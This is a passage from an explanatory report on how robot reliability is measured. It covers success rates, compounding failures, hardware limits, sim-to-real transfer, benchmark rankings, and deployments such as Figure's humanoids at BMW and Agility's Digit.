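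The team took precautions against both bias and chance. Evaluators did not know which policy was controlling the robot, and trials of the different policies were mixed in random order. Evaluators set up the same starting scene for each policy by lining up the objects with a reference picture laid over the camera image. They then answered yes-or-no questions about each stage, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the trials and found a 2.3% discrepancy in the recorded successes.

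Testing policies in random order is useful because robots change from hour to hour. Google Research's *The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics* points out that robots suffer knocks and wear, that changes in light affect what they perceive, and that battery charge affects the force of their motors. If a laboratory tests its old policy in the morning and its new one in the afternoon, a difference in results may be due to battery charge rather than the policies.

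Overall, the policies with broad training did better. The policy trained only to set a breakfast table failed in all 50 attempts. The policy with broad training sometimes succeeded, and it made more progress on average even with only 15% of the examples for that task. Fifty trials are too few to detect smaller differences, because the confidence interval is still generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide. Barreiros and colleagues warn that "many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise".

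*A careful examination of large behavior models* reports a programming error, discovered after the tests, that had distorted some of the training data. Repeating the real-world trials would have cost too much, so the researchers estimated the error's effect in simulation and found little difference under normal conditions. The companion dataset gives the outcome of each trial, so others can redo the statistics.

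A precise success rate can still be hard to interpret because it depends on how difficult the tester makes the task. The Toyota team aimed for tasks on which policies would succeed about half the time, since that makes differences between policies easiest to see. Epoch AI cites a Google DeepMind robot that laced a shoe successfully 70% of the time in an easy version of the task and 40% in a messy one.

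An average success rate also doesn't show where the failures occur. A robot that always succeeds on the left half of a table and never on the right scores 50%, the same as one that fails at random half the time, but a factory could use the first robot by keeping everything on the left. Liao and colleagues ran 2,331 real trials on three tasks, varying the object's position, the height of the table and the camera's viewpoint. They also developed a method for picking the most informative condition to test next. With a limit of 100 trials, it typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials than choosing conditions at random.

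### Tasks with many steps

Small failure rates add up when a task has many steps, as with the moves in Atlas's obstacle-course routine. If a robot has to complete 50 steps and each works 99% of the time, it will complete all 50 only about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). To finish 99% of such tasks, it could fail at only about one step in 5,000.

This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that any failure ruins the task, but failures may cluster. If a robot drops everything in one badly lit room and nothing elsewhere, it will finish more than 60% of its tasks, because most of the failures occur in the same few tasks.

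Recovering from failures can make an even bigger difference. Suppose the robot notices half of its failed steps and retries each of those once, again with a 99% chance of success. It will then finish about 78% of its tasks, about the same as if each step failed half as often. If it notices and retries every failed step, it will finish 99.5%.

Companies now compete on how well their robots recover from errors. A RoboticsTomorrow (2025) article on DYNA's first model says that other models often hit errors they can't recover from after an hour or two. Robotics & Automation News (2025) says that other models' success rates tend to level off at around 80% on single attempts at complex tasks. Both articles were part of the publicity for DYNA's launch, so they are weak evidence about its rivals. In DYNA's August 2026 comparison with its own older type of model, DYNA-2 recovered by itself when something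 disturbed it while it was chopping food or clearing a workspace, whereas the older model failed and needed a person.

A robot can refold a badly folded napkin, but it can't reverse mistakes such as overcooking an egg or breaking a glass. Epoch AI considers cooking especially hard because a robot can't rescue food that it has spoiled by acting too late.

Long tasks also require memory. Understanding AI reports that Physical Intelligence's latest model can remember up to 15 minutes of its own work by compressing what it has seen into text. Theophile Gervet, the president of the startup Genesis AI, isn't worried about this limit, because he thinks robotics companies should build skills that last five to ten minutes and expects developers of general-purpose AI to supply the long-range planning. But the skills and the planning may be hard to separate, because people often change their plans after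 learning something partway through a job. For example, someone who finds a rotten board while fitting a cabinet needs a new plan, and a separate planner could make one only if it received that information.

### Success rates for particular tasks

Most of the best-known success rates come from the companies themselves.

| Task | Reported | Success rate | Speed | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
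| Folding napkins | April 2025 | 99.4% of more than 850 | 60% of human speed | DYNA |
| Folding towels for commercial clients | Early 2026 | 99% of more than 200,000 | Not given | DYNA |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Early 2026 | 95% | About 5 times slower than a person on simple items | Physical Intelligence |
| Folding jeans and other harder items | Early 2026 | 75% | At least 10 times slower on jeans | Physical Intelligence |
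| Turning package labels for a scanner | 2025 | About 95% | 4.05 seconds per package | Figure |
| Picking varied items in warehouses | Early 2026 | Above 99% | Close to human speed | Roboticists whom Epoch AI interviewed |
| Chores in 30 unfamiliar homes | September 2026 | 56% | Not given | Figure |

DYNA's towel results are the strongest evidence here about paid work. The 200,000 towels over three months work out to about 2,200 a day, of which about 22 would have failed the check. With so many towels, luck can't explain the result, though it would help to know how strict the check was. The napkin run was much smaller, and its roughly five failures in 850 are compatible with a true success rate between 98.6% and 99.8%.

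Towels and napkins are also simpler than what most households wash. A robot with Physical Intelligence's success rates would misfold about one T-shirt in twenty and one pair of jeans in four. Many owners would tolerate this because a badly folded shirt is still clean, but few would accept the same failure rate from a robot that carries their glasses. Epoch AI thinks a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability could find a large market even at about $20,000.

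Package sorting has improved since Figure's hour-long film. On May 13, 2026, the company began livestreaming its humanoids placing small packages on a conveyor belt, barcode down. It had planned to stop after eight hours but carried on, and after 24 hours the robots had sorted more than 28,000 packages, according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. OODA Loop's *Figure AI’s Humanoid Robots Sort 88,000 Packages in 72 Hours* says that Figure meant to continue until a robot broke down. Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026) reports a total of about 249,560 packages by 200 hours, which is one every 2.9 seconds.

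Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced "zero failures" after the first day, but he was evidently not counting misplaced packages. In Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, the roboticist Ayanna Howard points to packages placed with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot knocked off the conveyor. If the robots still got 5% of labels wrong, they would have misplaced more than 12,000 packages in 200 hours, none of which would be a "failure" in Adcock's sense.

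The run is better evidence about stoppages. If the line really worked for 200 hours without one, the 3/*n* rule suggests an average of at least 67 hours between stoppages. However, this figure is for the whole team of robots. Individual robots may have failed much more often, because a robot's software triggered a reset when it got stuck, and a robot that needed charging or repair could walk away while another took its place. Those failures might not matter to a warehouse operator who could afford the spare robots.

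The packages may also have been less varied than the total suggests. Jesse Coors-Blankenship, an investor, told Business Insider that the conveyor was a loop that brought the same packages round repeatedly. Sorting the same packages over and over shows that a robot can keep going, but provides little evidence about how it would handle a wider variety. Howard was impressed by the length of the run but thought the robots still looked like a "science project". Jonathan Hurst, who co-founded Agility Robotics, said his company had done the same thing two years earlier.

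Figure also raced its robots against a human intern for ten hours. The intern won by 12,924 packages to 12,732, a difference of 1.5%, according to My AI News' *Figure AI Humanoid Robot Narrowly Loses to Human Intern* (2026). The result casts doubt on Epoch AI's estimate that the robot in the 2025 film was about four times slower than an average worker. That estimate implies that a worker handles about one package a second, but the intern averaged 2.8 seconds per package. One intern is not a representative sample of warehouse workers, and the two set-ups differed, but the robot was probably closer to human speed in 2025 than Epoch AI estimated.

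Warehouse picking has a longer commercial record but less public data. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm, moves items as different as books and bags of sweets, and calls a person in the rare cases it can't handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes, apparently faster than people, once an employee has brought it to the right place. The roboticists Epoch AI interviewed put reliability in such warehouses above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. The difference matters to customers because a robot that makes 6,000 picks a day would fail 60 times at 99% and six times at 99.9%.

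Robots are much less reliable in unfamiliar homes, but they are improving quickly. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that Figure's success rate rose from 9% to 56% after the company trained its model on recordings of people doing chores. The robot, the task data and the design of the model stayed the same. Koetsier doesn't give the number of attempts, but chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gain even if Figure had made only one attempt in each of the 30 homes. In that case, 17 successes would give a confidence interval of about 37% to 75%, and three would give 2% to 27%. DYNA reports a gain of similar size on high-precision manufacturing tasks, from 20% to between 80% and 90%, after more training on video of people. Small trials are enough to detect improvements this large, but not an improvement from 95% to 99%.

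### Heat, wear and falls

Hardware can limit how long a robot works, however good its software is. One of the most common humanoids, the G1 from the Chinese company Unitree, overheats. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that a year or two earlier, a G1 could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for about five minutes and then had to cool down for 30 to 60 minutes. It could work at most about 14% of the time. Unitree has since improved the design, and operators now get five to 15 minutes of work for every ten minutes of rest, or between 33% and 60% of the time. A factory would still need about two robots to keep one working.

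The problem may be worse for Unitree than for other makers because it keeps its prices low and uses cheaper parts. It also sells many robots to researchers, so outsiders know more about its faults than about its competitors'.

Batteries also limit how long robots can work. Epoch AI found that the best four-legged robots run for at most two hours, while wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours. Figure kept charged robots ready to take over during its livestream, but a family with one humanoid would have to wait for it to charge.

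Wear is harder to measure than heat, because it may not show up until long after a trial has ended. The loose-cable fault that made some of Agility's robots fall over appeared only after thousands of steps. It was also hard to diagnose, because the cable slipped back into place whenever the robot straightened its leg. Testing more robots at once would not necessarily have revealed the fault. A hundred new robots that each work for ten hours provide 1,000 hours of data, but none has run long enough to develop a fault that appears after 100 hours. Mean time between failures can therefore be high in a new fleet and fall as the robots age.

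A breakdown can be dangerous in a legged robot. Most humanoids stay upright by constantly adjusting their balance, so they will fall if heat, a flat battery or a loose cable stops their motors. A success rate doesn't reflect this risk. A robot that falls on someone once in 10,000 hours could be unacceptable in a home, even though dropping one towel in a hundred would only be a nuisance.

Companies have tried different ways to keep humanoids from hurting people. When Understanding AI spoke to Agility in 2026, the company kept its working humanoids in enclosures, away from people, and planned to let them out once they could slow down or stop when anyone came near. By late September, Koetsier had reported that Agility had launched Digit 5, a humanoid that works without a safety cage. 1X made Neo light and soft so that a fall would do less harm. Other makers use wheels, which are cheaper and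 keep a robot upright when the power fails, but a wheeled robot can't climb stairs.

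## Transfer from simulation and training conditions to new settings

A robot that folds 95% of T-shirts correctly in its maker's laboratory may do much worse in a customer's bedroom. Transfer means maintaining performance when conditions differ from those in training. Measuring it requires success rates under both familiar and new conditions.

X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) compares four robot policies on simulated tabletop tasks. The company's newest model succeeded 53.9% of the time under familiar conditions and 34.3% under new ones, so it kept 64% of its success rate. Another of the company's models kept 78%, but its success rate was only 4.1% under familiar conditions and 3.2% under new ones.

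### What can change

Robots handle some changes in their surroundings much better than others, and a company that says its robot works in "new environments" may have changed only the lighting.

New lighting and backgrounds change the camera images but not the robot's task. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a simulated test from the chip company NVIDIA, had policies put a banana in a bowl and do one similar task under varied conditions. Physical Intelligence's 2025 model, π0.5, succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts when the researchers changed the light's colour or brightness or added moving shadows, and in 85% with new backgrounds. Its predecessor, π0, failed every time with the shadows.

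X Square Robot got a much worse result with robots that had to drive to an object, pick it up and carry it elsewhere. Its newest model's success rate fell from 58% to 5% when only the background and the look of the table changed. The company had recorded its simulated training examples in a single green booth, whereas the policies in RoboLab had learned from DROID, a large collection of recordings of real robots in varied scenes. This probably explains much of the difference in results, although the carrying tasks were also longer.

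Small changes in position can also lower success rates. π0.5 succeeded in 95% of attempts when objects started up to 20 centimetres from their usual places, but in 62.5% when they started up to 30 centimetres away. Moving the camera on the robot's wrist reduced the success rate to 60%.

New objects are harder for a robot than new backgrounds because it may have to move differently. Pete Florence, the chief executive of Generalist, told Understanding AI that new backgrounds were basically "solved" for his company. He was less sure that a robot that had learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip could do the same with a backpack that had buckles. A new home combines unfamiliar lighting, objects and layouts.

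Robots can also fail because someone words an instruction differently. Across all 120 RoboLab tasks, π0.5's success rate fell from 28.0% to 15.3% when the researchers made the instructions vaguer. In X Square Robot's test, the newest model succeeded 52.5% of the time on instructions built around "and", but 2.5% of the time on negative ones.

New tasks require a robot to combine or extend its skills. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 policies in simulation. Some of the tasks had instructions that the robot could not match to familiar examples, and the best policy completed 1.7% of these. Expert operators steering the simulated robot completed about 80%, so the tasks were feasible.

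Developers usually need new training examples to move a policy to a different robot body, because the same elbow angle puts the gripper in a different place if the forearm is longer. RoboDojo includes trials on three types of physical robot, but the researchers trained a separate version of each policy for each type, so the trials don't measure transfer between bodies.

### Learning to walk in simulation

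A robot can practice in a simulation at little expense, and its falls do no damage. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how a system performs in a computer model of the world and how it performs in the real world.

Developers typically begin training a walking robot by modelling its limbs, joints and motors in a physics simulator. They run thousands of copies at once, all controlled by the same untrained network, so the first movements are more or less random. Each copy earns points for moving in the requested direction and loses points for falling or wasting energy. A learning algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring movements more likely, and the copies try again. This can give a robot years of practice in a few hours or days.

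A network trained in only one simulated world might come to depend on that world's errors. Developers therefore train it in many copies of the simulation and vary the physics between them, which roboticists call domain randomisation. One copy might have a slippery floor, while in others the robot might have a heavier body, weaker motors or a longer delay between command and movement. Some copies also apply random pushes to the robot.

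Let φ stand for these physical settings, and let R(π, φ) be the points that policy π earns under them. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average R across the range of φ. A gait that works at only one level of friction will score badly. If the real robot and floor fall within the range, they are another variation of the settings used in training.

Walking suits this method because relatively few physical properties matter, and developers can measure most of them or vary them over a range in simulation. A hard floor barely changes when the robot steps on it. The robot also corrects its balance many times a second, and a foot that lands two centimetres off target usually does no harm. On flat ground it can walk without cameras, so the simulated images don't need to look real.

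*RoboColiseum* (2026), which describes a platform for testing policies, warns that constant correction through strong feedback can also hide differences between the simulated robot and the real one. This correction helps a robot stay upright, but it may lead developers to trust the same simulator for tasks where small errors matter.

### Friction, contact and soft objects

A difference in friction alone can make a robot drop a mug that it held securely in simulation. Suppose a gripper holds a half-kilogram mug, which weighs about 4.9 newtons, between two fingers. The grip holds if 2μN is at least 4.9 newtons, where N is the force from each finger and μ is the coefficient of friction. If the simulator sets μ at 0.5, each finger needs to apply 4.9 newtons, and a policy might learn to apply 6 for safety. If the real mug is wet and μ is 0.3, each finger needs to apply about 8.2 newtons, so a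 robot that still applies 6 will drop it.

Developers could randomise friction, but the policy might then learn to always squeeze with nine newtons. That works for the mug but could crush a paper cup. Walking robots can often use one cautious gait on many floors, but a robot that grips things has to work out what it is holding, from sight or touch, and adjust, because no single grip suits every object.

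Contact also turns small errors into large ones. A key that is a millimetre too far left hits the metal plate instead of entering the lock, and the forces on the robot change abruptly. Soft objects are also difficult because they change shape. A simulator can describe a rigid block's position and orientation with six numbers, but a crumpled shirt may take thousands. Understanding AI gives the example of a pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water, which all behave differently when someone picks them up.

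Current simulated tests include few of these problems. RoboLab uses rigid objects on tables, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully capture cloth, cables and bags, or tasks that need precise force control.

X Square Robot tried to make its simulated arms move like its real ones. It recorded real movements, replayed the same commands in simulation and adjusted two controller settings until the paths agreed to within millimetres. However, the company notes that the best settings for reproducing a path may not be the best for handling objects, because contact forces also depend on the object.

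The company then tested a policy trained only on real recordings in eight tasks, both on a real robot and in simulation. The real robot placed a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of attempts, but the simulated robot never succeeded. When it misplaced the glasses, their legs could fold, and the policy could not recover from that unfamiliar situation.

The success rates for putting a spoon in a bowl were much closer, at 100% in reality and 80% in simulation. But the real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, while the simulated one needed about ten. Retrying could hide this gap in the success rates, as long as a failed try did no lasting harm.

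### Testing in simulation

Developers also use simulation to test policies, including ones they didn't train there. The policies in RoboLab were trained on real-world recordings and run in the simulator only for the test. In many older benchmarks, developers train and test a policy in the same simulator, so a high score may reflect the simulator's quirks and doesn't show that the policy would work on a real robot.

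Stanford University's AI Index 2026 reports scores of 89.4% on RLBench and 12.4% on BEHAVIOR-1K. Both benchmarks are simulated, and Yang and colleagues list them together as such. RLBench consists of fairly narrow tasks, while BEHAVIOR-1K covers 1,000 everyday household activities, so the contrast is evidence that policies struggle with broad household work even in simulation. People often misread it as evidence that robots succeed in simulation and fail in reality, but it doesn't measure the simulation-to-reality gap.

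Measuring that gap requires real trials for comparison. Several research groups use the trials from *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), which compared seven policies at seven universities on the same type of robot arm. Evaluators chose their own scenes and tasks, then ran two policies in turn from closely matched starting positions without knowing which policies they were. They scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and picked the better one.

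The researchers collected 612 such comparisons. To check the method, they also had evaluators run the other five policies on each task, which brought the total to 4,284 runs. The paired comparisons matched the ranking from the full set of runs more closely than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

The Bradley–Terry model is a standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking. It gives each policy an ability score θ and sets the probability that evaluators prefer policy A to policy B at 1/(1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)). Atreya and colleagues found that a version that also accounts for task difficulty worked better. The standard model uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The scores therefore can't show whether the best policy completes 9% or 90% of its tasks.

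### What a high correlation means

A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still give the wrong success rates. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time in reality, and 40%, 30% and 20% in simulation. The correlation between the real and simulated rates is 1, the highest possible value, but each simulated rate is half the real one. The simulator would help a developer choose the best policy, but it would give a customer the wrong failure rate.

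Yang and colleagues gave each policy ten attempts at each of RoboLab's 120 simulated tasks. The success rates were 28.0% for π0.5, 15.5% for a variant of π0 called π0-FAST, 5.0% for π0 and 3.4% for a policy based on Google's PaliGemma model. RoboArena's real trials put these four in the same order. That is encouraging, but four policies have only 24 possible orders, so a random ranking would match about 4% of the time. The matching order also doesn't make 28.0% an estimate of π0.5's success rate in reality.

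Some simulators differ too much from reality even to rank policies trained only on real recordings. *MESA* (2026) tested such policies in its own simulator, and their success rates were too low for a reliable ranking. After the policies received further training in the simulator, their ranking broadly agreed with RoboArena's.

X Square Robot's headline correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real results covers eight tasks for a single policy. It suggests that tasks on which the real robot makes good progress tend to go well in simulation, but doesn't show that the simulator would rank several policies correctly. The figure also uses progress scores, which give credit for partly finished tasks. For complete successes, the correlation was 0.74. On the five easier tasks alone it was 0.96, so most of the disagreement came from the three that needed precision.

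Chen and colleagues tested ten policies both in simulation and on real robots. The rank correlation between the published average scores in the two settings is about 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. π0.5 came first in both settings, but InternVLA-A1 came eighth in simulation and second on real robots. The two sets of tasks were different, which may explain some of the disagreement. The researchers also mention causes that their simulation can't fully capture, such as motor delays, camera noise and unstable contact.

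A newer approach replaces hand-written physics with a neural network trained on video. The network predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each movement, and the policy responds to the predicted images. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between its results and RoboArena's leaderboard across eight policies. The test took 100 hours of computing on a high-end chip, which is far less effort than running thousands of real trials.

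*AnyRank* (2026) tested an earlier video model on seven RoboArena policies and also found a high overall correlation, but the correlation depended on including one particular policy. Among the other six, the model was a poor guide to which policy was better.

A single very weak policy can produce a high correlation even when the simulator ranks the other policies wrongly. Suppose five policies have real scores of 5, 50, 52, 54 and 56, and simulated scores of 5, 56, 54, 52 and 50. The simulator has reversed the order of the best four, yet the correlation is about 0.98. *RoboWorld*'s result is stronger than this example because its rank correlation was also high, at 0.970. The findings of *AnyRank* and *RoboWorld* may both be correct, since *AnyRank* used a different video model and only 40 scenes, and *RoboWorld* found that agreement improved with more trials.

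Video models may also predict success too often. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that most robot recordings show successful attempts, so a network trained on them has few examples of what happens when a gripper closes too early or misses. They try to correct this by altering the movements in successful recordings and rewarding the network for predicting physically plausible results.

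### Memorised scenes

Yang and colleagues criticise LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, because training and testing often take place in nearly identical scenes. A policy could therefore score highly by repeating memorised movements that suit those scenes, without learning to find and handle the objects.

A policy that does well in clean scenes can fail when the surroundings change. RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark with 50 tasks for two-armed robots, tests each policy in clean scenes and again with randomised surroundings. On the leaderboard as of August 10, 2026, given in *XPolicyLab* (2026), FastWAM ranked first in clean scenes with a 77.8% success rate, but succeeded only 1.9% of the time in randomised ones. π0.5 ranked third in clean scenes with 70.7%, and its 46.0% in randomised scenes was the highest rate among the top ten. Although FastWAM leads the headline ranking, π0.5 would be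 a much better choice for a robot in a changing environment.

The size of the drop depends on how much the testers change. RoboTwin adds at most ten distracting objects, while RoboDojo adds up to 25 and varies the lighting, backgrounds and target objects. Randomising the scenes in RoboDojo cut nearly every policy's score by more than 60%. π0.5 lost 72% of its score, and Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, which had the best score in standard scenes, lost 93%.

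These large drops in score don't prove that policies memorise everything, because a policy may recognise the right object in a cluttered scene and still misjudge its position by a few centimetres, or bump into something and fail to recover. Chen and colleagues found that a policy with extra training in spatial relationships kept more of its score than π0.5, the policy it was based on, but still lost 67%.

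RoboDojo is also difficult in its standard form. In July 2026, the highest average success rate was 8.8% in simulation and 12.8% on real robots. Expert operators steering the robots succeeded in 76% of simulated attempts and every real one. The hardware could therefore do all the real tasks, and the failures came from the policies. By August 4, a new model from the company Galaxea had raised the simulated record to 14.9%, but the best result on real robots was still π0.5's 12.8%.

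### New products, homes and tasks

Most working robots avoid the need for broad transfer. Galbot's robot in the Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, for example, needs five minutes of training for each new product. That may be acceptable to a warehouse, which knows what it stocks, but a household would find it much more annoying to train a robot for every new kitchen item. Understanding AI says nearly all humanoid deployments follow a similar pattern. Companies choose tasks that vary too much for ordinary automation but not too much for current AI.

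Epoch AI considers laundry and tidying exceptions to the general failure of robots' skills to transfer to new settings, because Physical Intelligence's models have handled both in homes and with objects they had not seen before. Unfamiliar appliance controls and unexpected conditions, such as dried food on a plate or a nearly full dishwasher, remained open problems.

Outsiders have tested π0.5 more widely because Physical Intelligence lets others use it. It was the best policy in both RoboLab and RoboDojo's real trials, but its success rates were only 28.0% and 12.8%. These figures don't contradict the company's results in homes, since the tasks and robots differed and the company may be better at adapting its own model. Neither team tested π0.7, a newer model that Physical Intelligence described in 2026, so the scores may understate what the company can do now.

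The most ambitious recent claims are that Generalist's latest model and Skild AI's S1 can learn a new task from one demonstration. If these claims are correct, warehouse workers or people at home could teach a robot a chore by demonstrating it once, instead of recording hundreds of examples.

However, the "one demonstration" figure doesn't include the models' earlier training, and neither did Physical Intelligence's figure of nine hours of recordings per Olympic task. Understanding AI reports no success rate for either model, and it is unclear how closely the new tasks resembled old ones. Generalist's phone-packing demonstration in March was evidence of transfer to a new place, not to a new task.

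| System | What was new | Result | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galbot's warehouse robot | Products | Five minutes of training for each | Company figure; a reporter saw the robot at work |
| Physical Intelligence's home models | Homes and objects | Transfer shown for laundry and tidying | Company, reviewed by Epoch AI |
| π0.5 | Simulated tabletop tasks | 28.0% | Yang and colleagues |
| π0.5 | Backgrounds and tables, simulated | 1 success in 120 attempts | X Square Robot, a competitor |
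| Generalist's August 2026 model | Tasks | Learns from one demonstration; no success rate | Company |
| Skild AI's S1 | Tasks of up to ten minutes | Learns from one video; no success rate | Company |

General-purpose AI models not designed for robots may also transfer to new tasks. X Square Robot gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra images from a simulated robot's cameras and let it choose where to move the grippers. Under new conditions, it succeeded 36.2% of the time, compared with 34.3% for X Square Robot's own specialised policy. With ten attempts in each simulated setting, the difference is too small to show which is better.

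Astra did better than the specialised policy on tasks that required reasoning and worse on handling objects overall, though it did better on fine manipulation, by 38% to 16%. The simulation paused while Astra made each decision, which took more than 30 seconds. A real robot could wait that long before picking up a block, but it would have to react faster to catch a glass slipping from its gripper.

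## Pilots, shipments and working deployments

Tests can measure how well a robot works, but not whether anyone uses it. As evidence of use, companies usually publish a count of letters of intent, orders, robots built, robots shipped, pilots or production deployments. Headline writers often treat these counts as interchangeable, although a company can have thousands of orders and no production deployments.

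### What each count proves

A letter of intent states that a customer hopes to buy, but it usually commits nobody to anything, so it proves interest at most. An order is stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on the size of the deposit and whether the buyer can cancel. 1X's 10,000 orders for Neo showed that many people want a home robot, but not how well Neo does chores, because the buyers had not yet lived with one.

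Building robots in volume proves that a company and its suppliers can make them, but not that there is demand, because the company may keep the robots for itself. Shipping a robot normally means that someone else has taken delivery, but the recipient may be a laboratory, a school or a showroom.

A customer that agrees to a pilot must consider the robot safe and promising enough to try on site, but may still decide that it isn't worth the price. Some customers pay for the pilot itself. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics charges employers about $500,000 to test its humanoid, Digit, in their own operations. A robot maker could therefore truthfully say that it has paying customers while all of them are still deciding whether to buy.

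A production deployment shows that a robot can meet a site's normal standard. The best evidence that it is also worth the money is a customer buying more robots for the same job after learning the real costs from a pilot.

A carmaker may take a long time to reach even the pilot stage. BMW Group said in February 2026 that before starting a pilot, it assesses a robot on paper, tests it in the maker's laboratory on tasks from BMW plants, and then runs a short test in a plant. AEON, a wheeled humanoid from Hexagon, had its first test at BMW's Leipzig plant in December 2025, but BMW did not plan to start the pilot until summer 2026. A headline about "humanoids at BMW" could refer to either the test or the pilot.

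### Epoch AI's five stages

Epoch AI grades tasks on a five-stage scale. At the "early research stage", robots have shown only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means they have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints. A task is "validated in lab" once robots can do most of it in controlled settings with reasonable reliability. "Pilot deployment" means real use within a limited area or scope. "Production deployment" means commercial use that has proven economic value and meets the field's safety and quality standards.

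In early 2026, Epoch AI placed furniture assembly at the lowest stage. It judged robots significantly limited at connecting cables inside a PC and inserting small objects such as keys. Package sorting had been validated in the lab, and warehouse picking and navigation, as in food delivery, were in commercial use. Most household work was still in the lab, with laundry and tidying the closest to deployment.

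These grades depend on how broadly Epoch AI defines each task. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs, and it claims they are 99% reliable at human speed. This is impressive because the connectors hang on flexible cables, which twist and sag. Epoch AI still gave cable insertion a low grade because it had defined the task as wiring a PC inside its cramped case, which no robot had attempted. A narrow version of a task can be in use in a factory years before the general version is used outside the laboratory.

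Robots have since improved at several of these tasks, though not always enough to reach the next stage. Figure's 200-hour package-sorting run in May was much stronger evidence of endurance than its earlier hour-long film, but it was a livestreamed demonstration, not work for a customer, so it does not count as a pilot. Figure's 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes, reported in September, was a large improvement but also came from a test. Robots have moved into real workplaces most clearly in factories and warehouses, where customers have given humanoids a few narrow jobs.

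### Figure's robots at BMW

The best-documented of these jobs was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure AI's second humanoid, Figure 02, moved sheet-metal parts from a rack to a fixture in 2025 for conventional robot arms to weld. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robot ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars over 11 months. BMW gives almost the same figures but gives the period as ten months.

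Each cycle involved three parts, so 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, or one for each car. "Contributed to the production of 30,000 cars" therefore means that the robots placed about three pieces of metal per car.

Regular work appears to have filled only part of the 11 months. At ten hours a day, 1,250 hours of running time is 125 shifts, or 25 working weeks. This matches the six months of daily running that Figure mentions elsewhere on the page.

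Figure also lists the standards the job required. Each cycle had to take no more than 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. The company aimed to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift, with no human interventions. Figure does not state how often the robots met these targets, which readers could easily mistake for results. It mentions learning from "every intervention logged", which suggests that there were some. It says that the forearm was the part that failed most often, and that it redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model.

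The robots averaged one cycle every 150 seconds, completing 30,000 in 1,250 hours. They may still have met the 84-second requirement, because those hours may include a lot of time spent waiting for the line or practising. A worker who kept to 84 seconds would have finished the same number of cycles in 700 hours, or about 14 weeks of ten-hour shifts.

Figure had earlier described the work more ambitiously. In February 2025, its chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote on LinkedIn that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesman told Fortune (2025) that only one Figure robot worked at the plant at a time, and that it was practising with parts outside production hours. By early April the robot had moved to live production, but it was still a single robot doing the same limited task. Figure did not answer Fortune's questions.

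The final results show that the robots later did months of real work, so the partnership was more than publicity. But they did only the loading task BMW's spokesman had described, and Assembly Magazine (2025) counted two robots. Figure calls the project a "full deployment", while BMW calls it a pilot. BMW's word fits better, because the robots did one job for a limited period and then left the plant.

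BMW reported that movements trained in the laboratory had transferred to stable shift work faster than expected. In June 2026, BMW Group (2026) announced that the next model, Figure 03, would start on a logistics job, picking unsorted parts out of large containers and arranging them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs. The parts may have shifted or turned in the container, so this job tests the robot's perception more than the loading task did.

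Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) describes the new work as a "first demonstration" and gives no hours, success rate or cycle time. In August, BMW's head of logistics at the plant said the robots were "still slower than humans" but developing quickly, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*.

### Digit, UBTech and human speed

Agility's Digit has a longer commercial record. It has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic warehouse bins) for the logistics company GXO in Flowery Branch, Georgia. Agility says Digit has been in commercial use for nearly three years and names Amazon, Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm and the parts maker Schaeffler as customers.

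As Sellers points out, 100,000 totes is a small volume for a large distribution centre. A person moving one tote every 30 seconds would take about 830 hours to move that many, or five months of full-time work. The total is still useful evidence because it is far too large to come from a few carefully prepared attempts.

Agility also reported, in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission ahead of a planned stock market listing, that Digit had moved about 25,000 totes at Schaeffler's sites with roughly 98% "operational accuracy". If that means 2% of moves went wrong, there were about 500 errors. Whether a factory could accept this would depend on the kind of error, since a worker can straighten a crooked tote in a few seconds but a dropped one might stop the line.

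Agility's fleet was also small. IT Brief Australia reports data showing that Agility, Figure and Apptronik each shipped only tens of humanoids in 2025 and were still largely in pilot testing. This is compatible with three years of commercial use, because a small fleet can work for paying customers for years.

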